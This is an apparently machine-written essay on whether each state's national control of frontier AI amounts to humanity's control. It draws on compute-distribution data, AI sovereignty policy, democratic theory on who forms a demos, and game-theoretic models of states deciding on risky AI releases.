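# Whether the sum of national controls over advanced AI amounts to humanity's control

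## The claim that national controls add up, and what states now control

The summation claim is that if every state controls its own artificial intelligence (AI), humanity controls AI. It raises an old question in political philosophy about when something true of each part is also true of the whole. The claim also matters in practice because much of the binding law on AI is national. *Who controls data controls the future* (The Korea Times, 2026) counts about 90 governments that have drawn up a national AI strategy and 33 or more countries with binding AI laws.

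The claim matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text or images. Developers train such systems by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips in data centres, then sell access over the internet or publish the models for others to copy. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, according to a chart that the commentator Dror Poleg drew from a database of notable models. Use is far more widespread. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. They report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much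 of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Sovereignty traditionally means a state's supreme authority within its own territory. Jurisdiction is the narrower legal power to make and enforce rules for particular people, things or conduct. International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to data centres. The territorial principle allows a state to govern conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows a state to govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If an American company runs a data centre in Ireland, Ireland has jurisdiction because the building is there, and the United States has jurisdiction because the company is American.

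In its strongest form the summation claim is an argument in three steps:

1. Every AI system has hardware, a developer and users, and each of these falls under the jurisdiction of at least one state.
2. Every state governs the AI within its jurisdiction.
3. No AI system therefore escapes human control, and since the states between them govern nearly everyone on Earth, humanity controls AI.

The first step is hard to fault. Servers have to be somewhere, and moving a data centre offshore or into orbit would not take it out of every jurisdiction, since a ship on the high seas sails under a flag and a satellite has a state of registry. The second step is a supposition, which one can grant for the sake of argument and then compare with the facts. The problem is the conclusion, which infers that humanity controls all the systems from the premise that some state controls each one. Drivers can each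 be in full command of their cars and still end up in a traffic jam that none of them chose. Whether this counts against the claim depends on what control requires, which may be as little as some human authority over each system or as much as a common decision that humanity can carry out.

### What there is for a state to control

National control means a state's legal and practical power to decide how AI is built, sold and used within its jurisdiction. A government can exercise that power over the chips and data centres that AI runs on, the companies that develop it, the release of finished models, and how people use them.

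Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop them at a border. The US government restricts exports of advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them, and it tightened these controls in 2024 to slow China's military and technological progress (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*). According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers for data centres, with different standards of European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

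China is a clear example of state control over developers. Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are nominally private, but Tanner and colleagues describe them as increasingly part of state industrial policy and subject to government steering. The state also pays for much of the development, partly through an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. A state with no frontier developer can't exercise this kind of control. Singapore has its own project, SEA-LION, which builds models for Southeast Asia, partly to avoid a perceived "West Coast American bias" in existing ones.

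A government can forbid a developer to make a model available to others, or attach conditions to its release. Foreign firms often have difficulty releasing their models in China, and Chinese developers design theirs to adhere to "core socialist" values. Many other governments still leave most of the decision to the company. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of them into law.

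Every state has some authority over how AI is used, whether or not it has chips or developers. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, and sets a maximum fine of 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Korea Times. Governments also decide which systems their own offices use. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites an older case from Australia, which has no frontier developer. The government there introduced an automated scheme to detect mistaken social security payments and eventually had to cancel 400,000 debts it had wrongly issued.

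### Legal authority and actual ability

A state may have the legal authority to do any of these things but lack the ability. Malaysia has authority over its own ports, yet China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary by a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes the gap as consistent with chip smuggling. Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is not proof, but it fits other evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese engineers also used banned chips through cloud computing, which the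 American export controls of 2024 did not cover.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu provide the most useful framework for data centres in their study of AI compute (computing power) sovereignty. They ask three things about a country: how much AI compute is on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chipmakers come from. A country can do well on one and badly on the others.

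To map where AI computing power is located, researchers surveyed nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and they were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware fit for training AI, while the other nine could only run finished models. Of the 33, Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) takes from this line of work the terms "Compute North" for countries that can develop AI, "Compute South" for those that can mainly deploy it, and "Compute Desert" for those with no meaningful capacity.

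The survey puts 26 of the AI-equipped regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. These counts don't reflect the quantity of compute, because the method records whether a location has a given type of chip but not how many, a limitation the OECD acknowledges in *The geography of AI compute*. Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The customs estimate is therefore the better guide to which countries have the most compute, though the survey is better for identifying those that have none.

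Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host AI data centres owned by their own cloud companies, although the survey left out small local providers that may matter in their home markets. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

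Richardson and colleagues examined who operates data centres outside the United States, using 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. American companies operated 48 percent of these by investment value, and 56 percent among projects with reported AI applications. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total value, and domestic firms in the remaining countries operated 11 percent. These numbers are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, investment is a proxy for computing power, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. Even so, the figures are good reason for a government to doubt that it controls a data centre merely because the centre is on its land.

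Almost no country can supply its own AI chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even the United States, which has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, depends on factories in Taiwan.

A defender of the summation claim can accept all of this. The claim concerns what would follow if every state controlled its own AI, and a shortage of chips in most of the world shows only that this condition is not met at present. Overlapping jurisdiction is a harder problem for the claim. Suppose the US government orders an American operator in Ireland to cut off a customer, and the Irish government orders it to keep serving that customer. The operator can obey only one. If control includes the power to get one's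 way, the two states cannot both control that data centre. Separate national decisions cannot settle whose AI it is, so the phrase "its own AI" has no settled meaning until the states reach an agreement or the stronger one prevails.

### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Governments that want more control over AI call this "AI sovereignty", but the term has no single meaning. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, uses it for domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI needs. He calls sovereignty strong if all of these inputs are domestic, and weak if trusted allies have some control over them. Tanner and colleagues define it more loosely, as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI, and they argue that almost no country can achieve sovereignty over the whole supply chain. This is compatible with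 Frazier's view that governments are drifting towards the strong version, since they can pursue it without achieving it.

Many governments begin with data law because it is the easiest part. According to the Korea Times, most governments are working on only one of three aims: keeping citizens' data inside the country, owning the machines that process it, and setting the rules that AI systems must follow. A country that keeps its data at home can still lose control of it if a foreign company owns the machines.

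The motives Tanner and colleagues list are national security, economic advantage, the wish for AI that reflects local language and law, and a stronger voice in international rule-making. Recent events have strengthened the first two. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to American AI chips. Eighteen countries, by Frazier's count, would have had more or less unrestricted access, most others would have faced caps, and about 25 adversaries would have had no access. The Trump administration revoked the rule in May 2025, but its tariffs and its threats over Greenland gave allies new reasons to doubt the United States. Dependence on foreign companies means that access to AI "can be conditioned, restricted, or revoked", as CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* puts it. In March 2026 Iranian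 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Gulf and narrowly missed another. The Korea Times calls this the first military attack on commercial data centres, and reports that worldwide spending on sovereign AI may pass $100 billion this year.

Some of that money goes back to the companies governments want to depend on less. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says these products increase domestic control over computing, data and local versions of models, but often rearrange the dependence on foreign suppliers.

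If every such programme succeeded, the condition in the summation claim would be much closer to being met, but humanity would not necessarily have more control. Tanner and colleagues foresee isolated "AI islands" with incompatible standards, and companies that move to wherever the rules are loosest. Frazier expects cooperation to shrink as each state arms itself against the others, creating the hostile world they all feared. These are predictions, and agreements on common standards could prevent some of the damage. But they show how each state could gain control over its own AI while states became less able to act together.

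### Four checks on the sum

Even if every state fully controlled AI within its borders, the claim that national controls add up would still have to pass four checks. The first concerns cross-border externalities, the effects of one state's decisions on people in another. Tallberg and colleagues argue that AI's effects do not follow national borders, and that states with lighter regulation may gain an advantage, which tempts other states to loosen their own rules. Each state may then make a sensible choice for itself and still contribute to a result that none of them wanted.

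The claim also equates a government's control with its people's control, which is plausible only where the people can question, sanction and replace that government. Tanner and colleagues warn that in a country without democratic norms, a push for AI sovereignty can speed the loss of rights, for example through state surveillance and censorship. Even if such a country had complete national control over AI, its people would have little part in it.

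Adding up the citizens of every country leaves out stateless people, whom no state considers its nationals under its law. They still live under some government's rules on AI.

The last check is whether one state's decisions bind people outside it. The three-tier chip rule would have capped supplies to most of the world's countries, whose citizens had no vote on it, and the US export-control directive of June 2026 raises the same problem. The claim passes this check only if outsiders have some influence over such decisions, or if the decisions leave them in control of the AI they depend on.

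## What it would take for humanity to control something

Whether national controls amount to humanity's control depends on which of three readings of "humanity controls AI" is used. The weakest, control in human hands, requires every AI system to be under some human authority that can change it or shut it down. A stronger reading, equal say, requires each person to have a fair share of influence over decisions about AI that affect them. The strongest, collective decision, requires humanity to be able to form a common decision about AI and carry it out.

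In a hypothetical world, three countries, A, B and C, have a billion people each. The only frontier developer is in A, and A's government can order it to alter, withhold or delete any model. B and C regulate the use of AI within their borders, so they can punish a bank or hospital that misuses it. Every AI system is under a government's authority, so control is in human hands.

A's government now lets the developer publish a new model for anyone to download. Companies in A profit, while criminals use copies to defraud people in B and C. The two billion people in B and C had no influence over the release, so the world lacks equal say. Suppose most of the three billion would have preferred to wait a year while banks improved their defences. The three governments could together have arranged the delay, but they have no meeting, vote or treaty through which anyone could propose it, so the world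 also lacks collective decision.

Collective decision combines equal say with the ability to reach a decision and act on it. With equal say alone, all three billion people could vote on the release and still reach no clear result, or they could vote for a delay that A's government ignores. A world emperor could make a single decision about AI and enforce it everywhere, but it would be his decision rather than humanity's.

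The claim that national controls add up to humanity's control is most plausible if "humanity's control" means only that some government controls each system. National controls would achieve that, and it is worth having. But humanity already controls its nuclear weapons in this sense, since one of nine governments controls each warhead, and few people would find that reassuring.

Philosophers have defended a similar but more ambitious claim about democracy in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes a model of intergovernmental democratic states, in which world politics is democratic to the extent that each state is, because governments represent their citizens abroad. The model requires more than national control, since it depends on states being democratic and only about half are, by the encyclopedia's count. Its best-known defenders also wanted ties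 between the states. Immanuel Kant wanted the republics to join a federation, and John Rawls wanted them to share a body of international law. Without some such arrangement, B's voters would have no influence over what A releases, even if B were a perfect democracy.

### Who belongs to a demos, and whether it can function

A demos is a set of people entitled and able to decide together democratically. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) splits the problem of defining one into two questions. The compositional question is who should belong to the demos for a given set of issues. The performative question is what the group must be like to make decisions and act on them.

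Most earlier writers had concentrated on who should belong to the group. Some would include everyone the decisions might affect. Others would include people who share a culture and identity. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, for example, says that people belong to one community of fate if they care about each other's fate. List and Koenig-Archibugi point out that a group that meets either criterion may still be unable to decide anything. Their example is Iraq after the 2003 invasion, where there were good reasons to want the population to govern itself as one people, but the level of conflict at first made that impossible.

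They explain what a functioning group is by starting from a deliberately minimal definition of an agent. An agent is a system whose attitudes on the issues it faces can be described as beliefs and preferences, and which acts to satisfy those preferences in light of those beliefs. People and dogs are agents, while rocks and armchairs are not. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off to reach a set level.

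Some groups are agents too. A company can adopt a plan and pursue it, and a court of nine judges can deliver one judgment. A well-functioning state takes positions on a wide range of matters and acts on them. These groups have an organisational structure, which is the set of rules, procedures and conventions their members use to coordinate what they decide and do. Strangers in a subway carriage are each agents, but they have no such structure and do not form an agent together.

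Their working definition of a demos is therefore a collection of people, picked out by the right membership criterion, who could in principle organise themselves democratically and so function as a state-like group agent. Their conditions for organising democratically come from the political scientist Robert Dahl and include political equality, effective chances to take part, and control over the agenda.

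The word "could" in this definition refers to a capacity, which a group has if it does the thing in question in some feasible circumstances within reach of the actual ones. By this standard, the population of the European Union has moved closer to being a demos since integration began, while the population of Yugoslavia wasn't one as the country broke up. The definition doesn't require any institutions to exist yet. Passengers on a train stopped in a tunnel may well be capable of choosing a spokesperson and agreeing on a plan, but they have no plan until they do so. Likewise, if humanity is a demos in this sense, it could come to control AI collectively even if it has no such control today. Sceptics deny that humanity has even this capacity.

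### What a group needs before it can decide

List and Koenig-Archibugi propose two practical requirements for a demos. The first, external coherence, is that one can attribute consistent preferences to the group by some democratic criterion, such as majority rule. To show how this can fail, they imagine that the world's people face three options on climate change: all countries cut emissions (x), only rich countries do (y), or none do (z). The population divides into three equal groups with these rankings:

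- The first group prefers x to y, and y to z.
- The second group prefers y to z, and z to x.
- The third group prefers z to x, and x to y.

If the world's people were divided into three equal groups, two groups might prefer x to y, two y to z, and two z to x. Whichever option the world chose, two thirds of its people would prefer a particular alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no option counts as what the majority wants.

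The political scientist William Riker used such cycles to attack the idea of a general will, even within one country. If every possible ranking of the options is equally common, cycles become more likely as the number of people and options grows, which suggests a problem for a population of eight billion. List and Koenig-Archibugi reply that real preferences aren't spread so evenly, and that slight departures from evenness can make cycles much rarer. Researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in practice, but List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no such study that looked at preferences across borders, so the evidence about humanity is only indirect.

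Their other requirement is internal cohesion, meaning enough agreement for people to accept the group's decisions and help carry them out. Suppose the second group in the climate example grows to more than half the world. The majority's preferences are now consistent because they are that group's preferences. But the other two groups are as opposed as before, so joint action may be no easier.

For cohesion, it may be enough that people agree on what the issue is about, even if they want different things. List and Koenig-Archibugi call this meta-agreement. Take three options for a new AI model: publish it now, wait a year, or never publish it. If everyone sees this as a question of how much caution to apply, the options fall on a single scale, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Someone who wants to publish now will then prefer waiting a year to never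 publishing. The economist Duncan Black proved that such preferences, called single-peaked, produce no majority cycles, and that the median person's favourite beats or ties with every other option.

Someone who thinks a year's delay would only help the largest companies might prefer "now" to "never" and "never" to "wait". If enough people think this way, the group no longer has a common scale. The largest share of members whose preferences fit a single scale measures how close a group is to having a common one. In the climate example that share is two thirds, because any two of the three groups fit a common scale but all three together do not. List and Koenig-Archibugi compare the measure to a simple medical test, which is useful but fallible.

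List and Koenig-Archibugi offer the creation of the International Criminal Court as evidence that a divided world can become less divided. In the 1990s, one group of states wanted a strong, independent court. A second group, afraid that great powers would use the court against weaker states, wanted a weak court or none. A third wanted a court subordinate to the UN Security Council. They inferred each group's second and third choices from its arguments, and found the same cycle as in the climate example. Yet in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a fairly strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

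They attribute much of this shift to years of discussion. A coalition of more than 800 organisations supported the court, and campaigners gave small delegations free legal advice and translations. Discussion wasn't the only cause, since the conference chair had some power over the agenda and the final package contained concessions. The case is better evidence about governments than about people, because each government's position stands in for its population's views. It also doesn't show whether states can carry out what they decide. A similar vote on AI would settle little if the United States and China were among the seven states voting against, because they have most of the world's AI computing power.

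### Joint ability and control

If every state controlled its own AI, states could together produce almost any outcome. One combination of their actions about AI would give a world in which nobody trains a model above a certain size, and another would give a world in which developers publish everything. The states have joint ability over an outcome if at least one combination of their actions would bring it about.

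Collective control also requires a procedure that selects one outcome based on what people want, and each state must then reliably do its part. Without these, the world still ends up with some combination of actions, but nobody has chosen it. The passengers in the subway carriage are jointly able to give every seat to the oldest among them, since each controls whether he sits or stands, but if nobody proposes it, the seats go to whoever boarded first.

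States that leave AI alone have sometimes, but not always, decided to do so. A parliament that votes down a bill has made a decision, because someone proposed the alternative and it could have passed. The three governments in the example made no such decision about a year's delay. A defender of the summation claim might answer that they did, because states can negotiate whenever they like. But each government chose its own policy, and none had a way to propose the delay to the others. A useful check is whether the result would have changed if people had wanted something else. In the example it would not have, even if all two billion people in B and C had changed their minds.

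In *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* (2017), Macdonald similarly separates the demos, which decides, from public power, her term for the institutional capacity to carry decisions out. She thinks theorists have neglected public power, though legitimate democratic government needs both. A UN General Assembly vote to stop training frontier models would be an attempt at a common decision with almost no public power to enforce it. The United States has plenty of power to enforce its export controls on chips, but the people they affect abroad had no part in the decision.

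Neither account requires a world government. Macdonald favours direct democratic control of many existing institutions, including some that aren't states. List and Koenig-Archibugi treat state-like agency as a matter of degree, with the European Union somewhere in the middle. A body with authority over only one matter, such as pre-release testing of frontier models, could therefore give humanity some collective control.

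### Who is owed a say

Giving people an equal say requires knowing who should have one, and a vote can't settle that. Someone would first have to decide who may take part in the vote, then who may take part in that decision, and so on without end. The political scientist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem. The two leading answers are the all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle.

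The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law. Its most influential modern defence is by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He saw that the obvious version is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and what it decides depends on who is in the group. If A publishes its model and people in B lose money to fraud as a result, they were owed a say, but it is too late to give them one. If A holds the model back, nobody in B is defrauded, so nobody there was owed a say. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom a decision might possibly affect. He accepts that this could mean giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives.

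The standard objection is that this principle includes far too many people. Dahl thought it was very likely the best principle available, but he recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Dahl also worried that every decision would need its own electorate, since a person may have a stake in a city's schools but none in its zoning.

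Fung and Gray reply that some of these supposedly absurd results are attractive. American policy has large effects in Latin America, and the people there have no democratic way to influence it. Influence also needn't mean an equal vote. It can grow with a person's stake, as when parents have more say in a school's affairs than its neighbours do, and it can take the form of a right to speak or a duty on officials to review the effects on outsiders. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, note that any full version of the principle must also specify whether all interests count or only especially significant ones. The reply to Dahl is much stronger if only significant interests count, because almost any law might affect almost anyone, and a say in all of them would be worth very little. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* bases inclusion only on people's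 essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives.

The all-subjected principle is that everyone subject to a rule or to coercion should have a say in it. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) applies this principle to border controls. Abizadeh starts from personal autonomy, which requires a sound mind, a decent range of options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always takes away some of that independence, even if it leaves a person many good options. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone subject to it, by giving them a real part in the political process. Border guards and the threat of deportation coerce foreigners as well as citizens. Abizadeh concludes that the demos has no limits in principle, and that a state may control its borders alone only if a process open to foreigners has given it that authority.

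The philosopher David Miller objected that border controls prevent people from doing one thing but don't coerce them, since they leave other options open. Abizadeh had already given an answer in his original argument. A slave with a kind master, plenty of good options and no wish to leave is still under threat if he tries to leave. Similarly, a law against murder applies to people who would never kill, and American border law applies to a Zambian who never plans to visit. They continued the dispute in 2010, when Abizadeh replied to Miller in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Another critique, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, uses examples to argue that a state's power to coerce foreigners has practical limits. It also argues that states owe democratic justification only to people who are subject to their coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

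Abizadeh has a good case that the Zambian is subject to a threat, but it is less clear that such a remote threat entitles her to much influence, and he partly concedes this. He would give the weakest rights of participation to foreigners for whom entry has little value, and perhaps the strongest to citizens. Both principles therefore become more plausible when influence varies with what a person has at stake. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even the best version of the all-subjected principle, so they suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

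The two principles give very different answers about who should have a say in the release of a frontier model. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, nearly everyone alive should have a say when A's developer publishes its model, including people who never use AI but have savings that a fraudster could take or a job that the model could do. Fung and Gray discuss a close parallel from a novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms. The countries that lose have no democratic way to object, so they send spies and soldiers.

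The all-subjected principle includes far fewer people, because publishing a model coerces nobody. People in A are owed a say because they are subject to the laws that allow or forbid the release. A pensioner in B who loses her savings is not owed one, since A's government has neither commanded nor threatened her. But if A's government forbids foreigners to download the model and backs the ban with penalties, she is subject to its coercion and is owed a say. It is odd for her to have a claim when A keeps a dangerous model from her but not when A releases it. The all-affected principle is the better guide for decisions about release, provided that it is limited to significant interests and gives more influence to those with more at stake.

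### Closing the gap between deciders and affected

A decision often affects far more people than share a government or a sense of belonging. List and Koenig-Archibugi describe two remedies. Identity-expanding strategies are meant to build a common identity among everyone affected, so that they can decide together. Externality-limiting strategies are meant to reduce a decision's effects on outsiders, so that the people who make the decision are also the people it affects.

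For AI, the first remedy might mean international citizens' assemblies, or joint institutions that run long enough for people to trust them. The second might mean that A's developer keeps its model on secure servers and doesn't publish it. *Defining the demos* (2012) supports the second remedy, arguing that democrats should focus more on what a group is allowed to do and less on who decides. By this reasoning, B's citizens don't need a vote in A if A isn't allowed to harm them.

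Each remedy has limits. A common identity takes years to form, while developers release new models every few months. Secure servers help only before a model is published, because nobody can recall copies already on thousands of computers. Limits on harm require someone to define harm and judge whether A has caused it. If A does this alone, B's citizens still have no say. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest choosing whichever remedy would produce a group that can function. That group may be A's own population for a model that A can keep secure, but it has to be much larger for a model that anyone can copy.

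### A test for any arrangement

The following questions apply equally to a company policy, a national law or a treaty:

1. Can some person or body stop or change every AI system that the arrangement covers?
2. Whom might its decisions seriously affect or coerce, and do those people have influence in proportion to their stake?
3. If they disagree, is there a procedure that produces one decision?
4. Can someone carry out that decision, even against governments or companies that opposed it?
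5. If people had wanted something else, would the outcome have been different?

If the answer to the first question is yes, humans have control, and if the answer to the second is yes, they have an equal say. They decide collectively only if the answers to all five questions are yes.

The EU's AI Act does fairly well if one counts only EU residents. Regulators can take a prohibited system off the market, residents elect the Parliament and most of the national governments that adopt EU law, and large fines give companies a reason to obey. The Act does worse if one counts everyone it affects. A developer may redesign the software a nurse in Kenya uses to satisfy European rules that she had no vote on. If every region had an equally good law, each could pass the test for its own residents, but there would still be no procedure for settling disagreements between regions.

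## How separate national decisions combine when effects cross borders

National controls can fail to add up to humanity's control even if every state is a perfect democracy. Suppose the world consists of ten states with equal populations, and each can carry out a risky AI project, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to copy. Each project brings 10 units of benefit to the state that carries it out and does 3 units of harm in every state, including that one. Voters everywhere know these numbers, and every government does what its voters want.

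Suppose ten states each vote on whether to go ahead with an advanced AI project that would bring that state 10 units of benefit and do 3 units of harm to every state, including itself. Going ahead makes a state 7 units better off whatever the others do, so all ten electorates vote for it. Each state then gains 10 but suffers 30 units of harm from the ten projects, which leaves it at −20. Each population got the policy it voted for, but all ten would have preferred that no state go ahead, which would have left every state at 0.

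This is a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), who studies how states cooperate, writes that decentralised decision-making in a one-off dilemma of this kind is "fatal to the collective good".

The voters in the example are well informed and their governments are honest, but each electorate can vote only on its own state's project. Although everyone would vote for all ten states to hold back, no state can make that decision because none controls the other nine.

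The example assumes that voters care mostly about themselves. If they gave foreigners' losses the same weight as their own, they would compare a benefit of 10 with a total harm of 30 and vote no. Their own state gains 7 on balance while the other nine lose 27 between them, so voters would still vote no if they gave foreign losses slightly more than a quarter of the weight they gave their own.

### When only a few states can go ahead

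Ten equally capable states are a poor model of frontier AI, since the United States and China have most of the computing power. Suppose only two of the ten can carry out the project. If both go ahead, each gains 10 and suffers 6 units of harm, for a net of +4. The other eight gain nothing and end at −6. The table shows the results for other numbers of capable states, assuming all of them go ahead.

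| States that can go ahead | Result for each of them | Result for each other state | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | −3 | −20 |
| 2 | +4 | −6 | −40 |
| 3 | +1 | −9 | −60 |
| 4 | −2 | −12 | −80 |
| 10 | −20 | none left | −200 |

With two leaders, a deal to hold back would take each from +4 to 0, so neither would want it. Three leaders would also lose from such a deal. Leaders gain from mutual restraint only when there are at least four of them, because four projects do 12 units of harm to each leader, which is more than the 10 units of benefit it receives.

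The threshold depends on how much of the harm falls on the leaders. If each project did 6 units of harm in every state, two leaders would each end at −2 and have good reason to make a deal. A leading government therefore has a selfish reason to negotiate if it expects an AI catastrophe to hit its own population as hard as any other, but not if it expects the harm to be mostly fraud and lost jobs abroad.

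Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that AI policy follows a similar pattern, in which those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Some of the leverage it describes belongs to companies, which the ten-state example leaves out.

List and Koenig-Archibugi distinguish two problems with global decisions, and the example shows both. The first is inefficiency, because the world gets too few things that would benefit everyone and too many that harm everyone. The second is a lack of legitimacy, because when states do solve such problems, the solution often reflects their relative power. With ten capable states, the problem is inefficiency, since they all lose. With two, the world as a whole still loses, but the other eight states also have no say in decisions that leave each of them worse off by 6. If the harm rose and the two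 capable states agreed to stop, the other eight would be safer but would still have had no say in the decision.

### What a bargain needs

Governments can agree to hold back, and when all ten states are capable they have reason to, because each would rather be at 0 than at −20. But each would still gain 7 by breaking the agreement. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains why such breaches are harder to prevent between states than within them. A state can tax and conscript its people to provide something they all need, such as national defence. The United Nations can't tax anyone, and states are free to stay out of a treaty. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep to it because they would be worse off if they broke it.

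Barrett argues that sustaining cooperation between states takes a threat of punishment that is both severe and credible. It is severe if a state would rather cooperate than be punished, and credible if the states that must carry it out would prefer to do so. Two countries can often make such a threat. The United States and Canada share the Great Lakes, and each can promise to reduce its pollution for as long as the other does. The threat is credible because if one cheats, the other has no reason to keep reducing its own pollution.

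Larger groups find it harder to enforce restraint. Suppose ten states agree that if any of them goes ahead, all the others will too. One state cheats, which leaves the other nine at −3 each. If they carry out the threat, each of them falls to −20. As a group they would do much better to let the cheat off, and a state thinking of cheating can work this out in advance.

Some of the states may still be able to cooperate. According to *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which borrows from research on environmental treaties, a voluntary coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If some of the ten states form a coalition and decide together whether its members hold back, the stable size is four. The other six states go ahead, leaving each member at −18 and each outsider at −8. If one member left, the remaining three would no longer gain by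 holding back, because each would avoid a loss of 9 but give up a gain of 10. The coalition would collapse and every state would be at −20, so members stay. A fifth state that joined would fall from −8 to −15, so outsiders stay out. The coalition reduces the world's total loss from 200 to 120, but most of the projects still run.

With two leaders, a bargain would have to include payment. Each leader would want at least 7 to stop, because it could gain that much by going ahead alone after the other had stopped. Stopping both projects would save the other eight states 6 each, or 48 in total. They could raise the necessary 14 by paying 1.75 each, much less than they would save.

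The outsiders may still fail to raise the money. No outsider would buy off a leader alone, because that would cost 7 and save the outsider only 3. Three outsiders could do so profitably by paying about 2.33 each, but the other five would benefit without paying, so every outsider would prefer to be among the five. Payment also rewards the ability to do harm, so a state that has never wanted such a project might start one to be paid to stop.

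Who pays also depends on who starts with the right to decide. If a leader may go ahead without asking, the others have to pay it to stop. If it needs their consent, it has to offer them 27 in compensation for a project that earns it only 7, so it drops the project. The project doesn't happen in either case, but in the first the others pay for their own safety. Bargaining can't settle who should start with the right to decide, because the parties need to know who has it before they can bargain.

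Promises must also bind the states that make them. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models a scheme in which each country promises to match part of the emissions cuts that others make. If countries are free to break the promise, they end up with the same emissions as before. An agreement about AI would also need a way to check whether a state had secretly broken it.

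States do sometimes meet these conditions. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) discusses the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, the protocol imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. Anomaly adds that substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap. A country may lose much more by giving up a frontier model, so the ozone case is weak evidence that states would cooperate in the same way on AI.

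A world government would not necessarily do better. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods points out that peoples want very different things, and that a world government would inevitably favour some of them over others. The ten-state example makes a common decision look easy because every state agrees about the costs and benefits.

### Two spheres of decision

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved, without measuring anyone's gains and losses, that separate authority can conflict with unanimous preferences. He illustrated this with two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same structure fits two states and an AI system.

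State A is cautious and state B is eager. A would like nobody to run the system, but if somebody must, A would rather run it itself, because it trusts its own safeguards more than B's. B wants somebody to use the system, and would rather A did, because it thinks that A needs it more. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- A: nobody runs it, A runs it, B runs it.
- B: A runs it, B runs it, nobody runs it.

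Each state then decides what happens on its own territory. A chooses not to run the system and B chooses to run it, although both states would prefer that A ran it instead. A can't prevent B from running it by running it first, because B would then run a copy as well, the result A likes least and B likes most.

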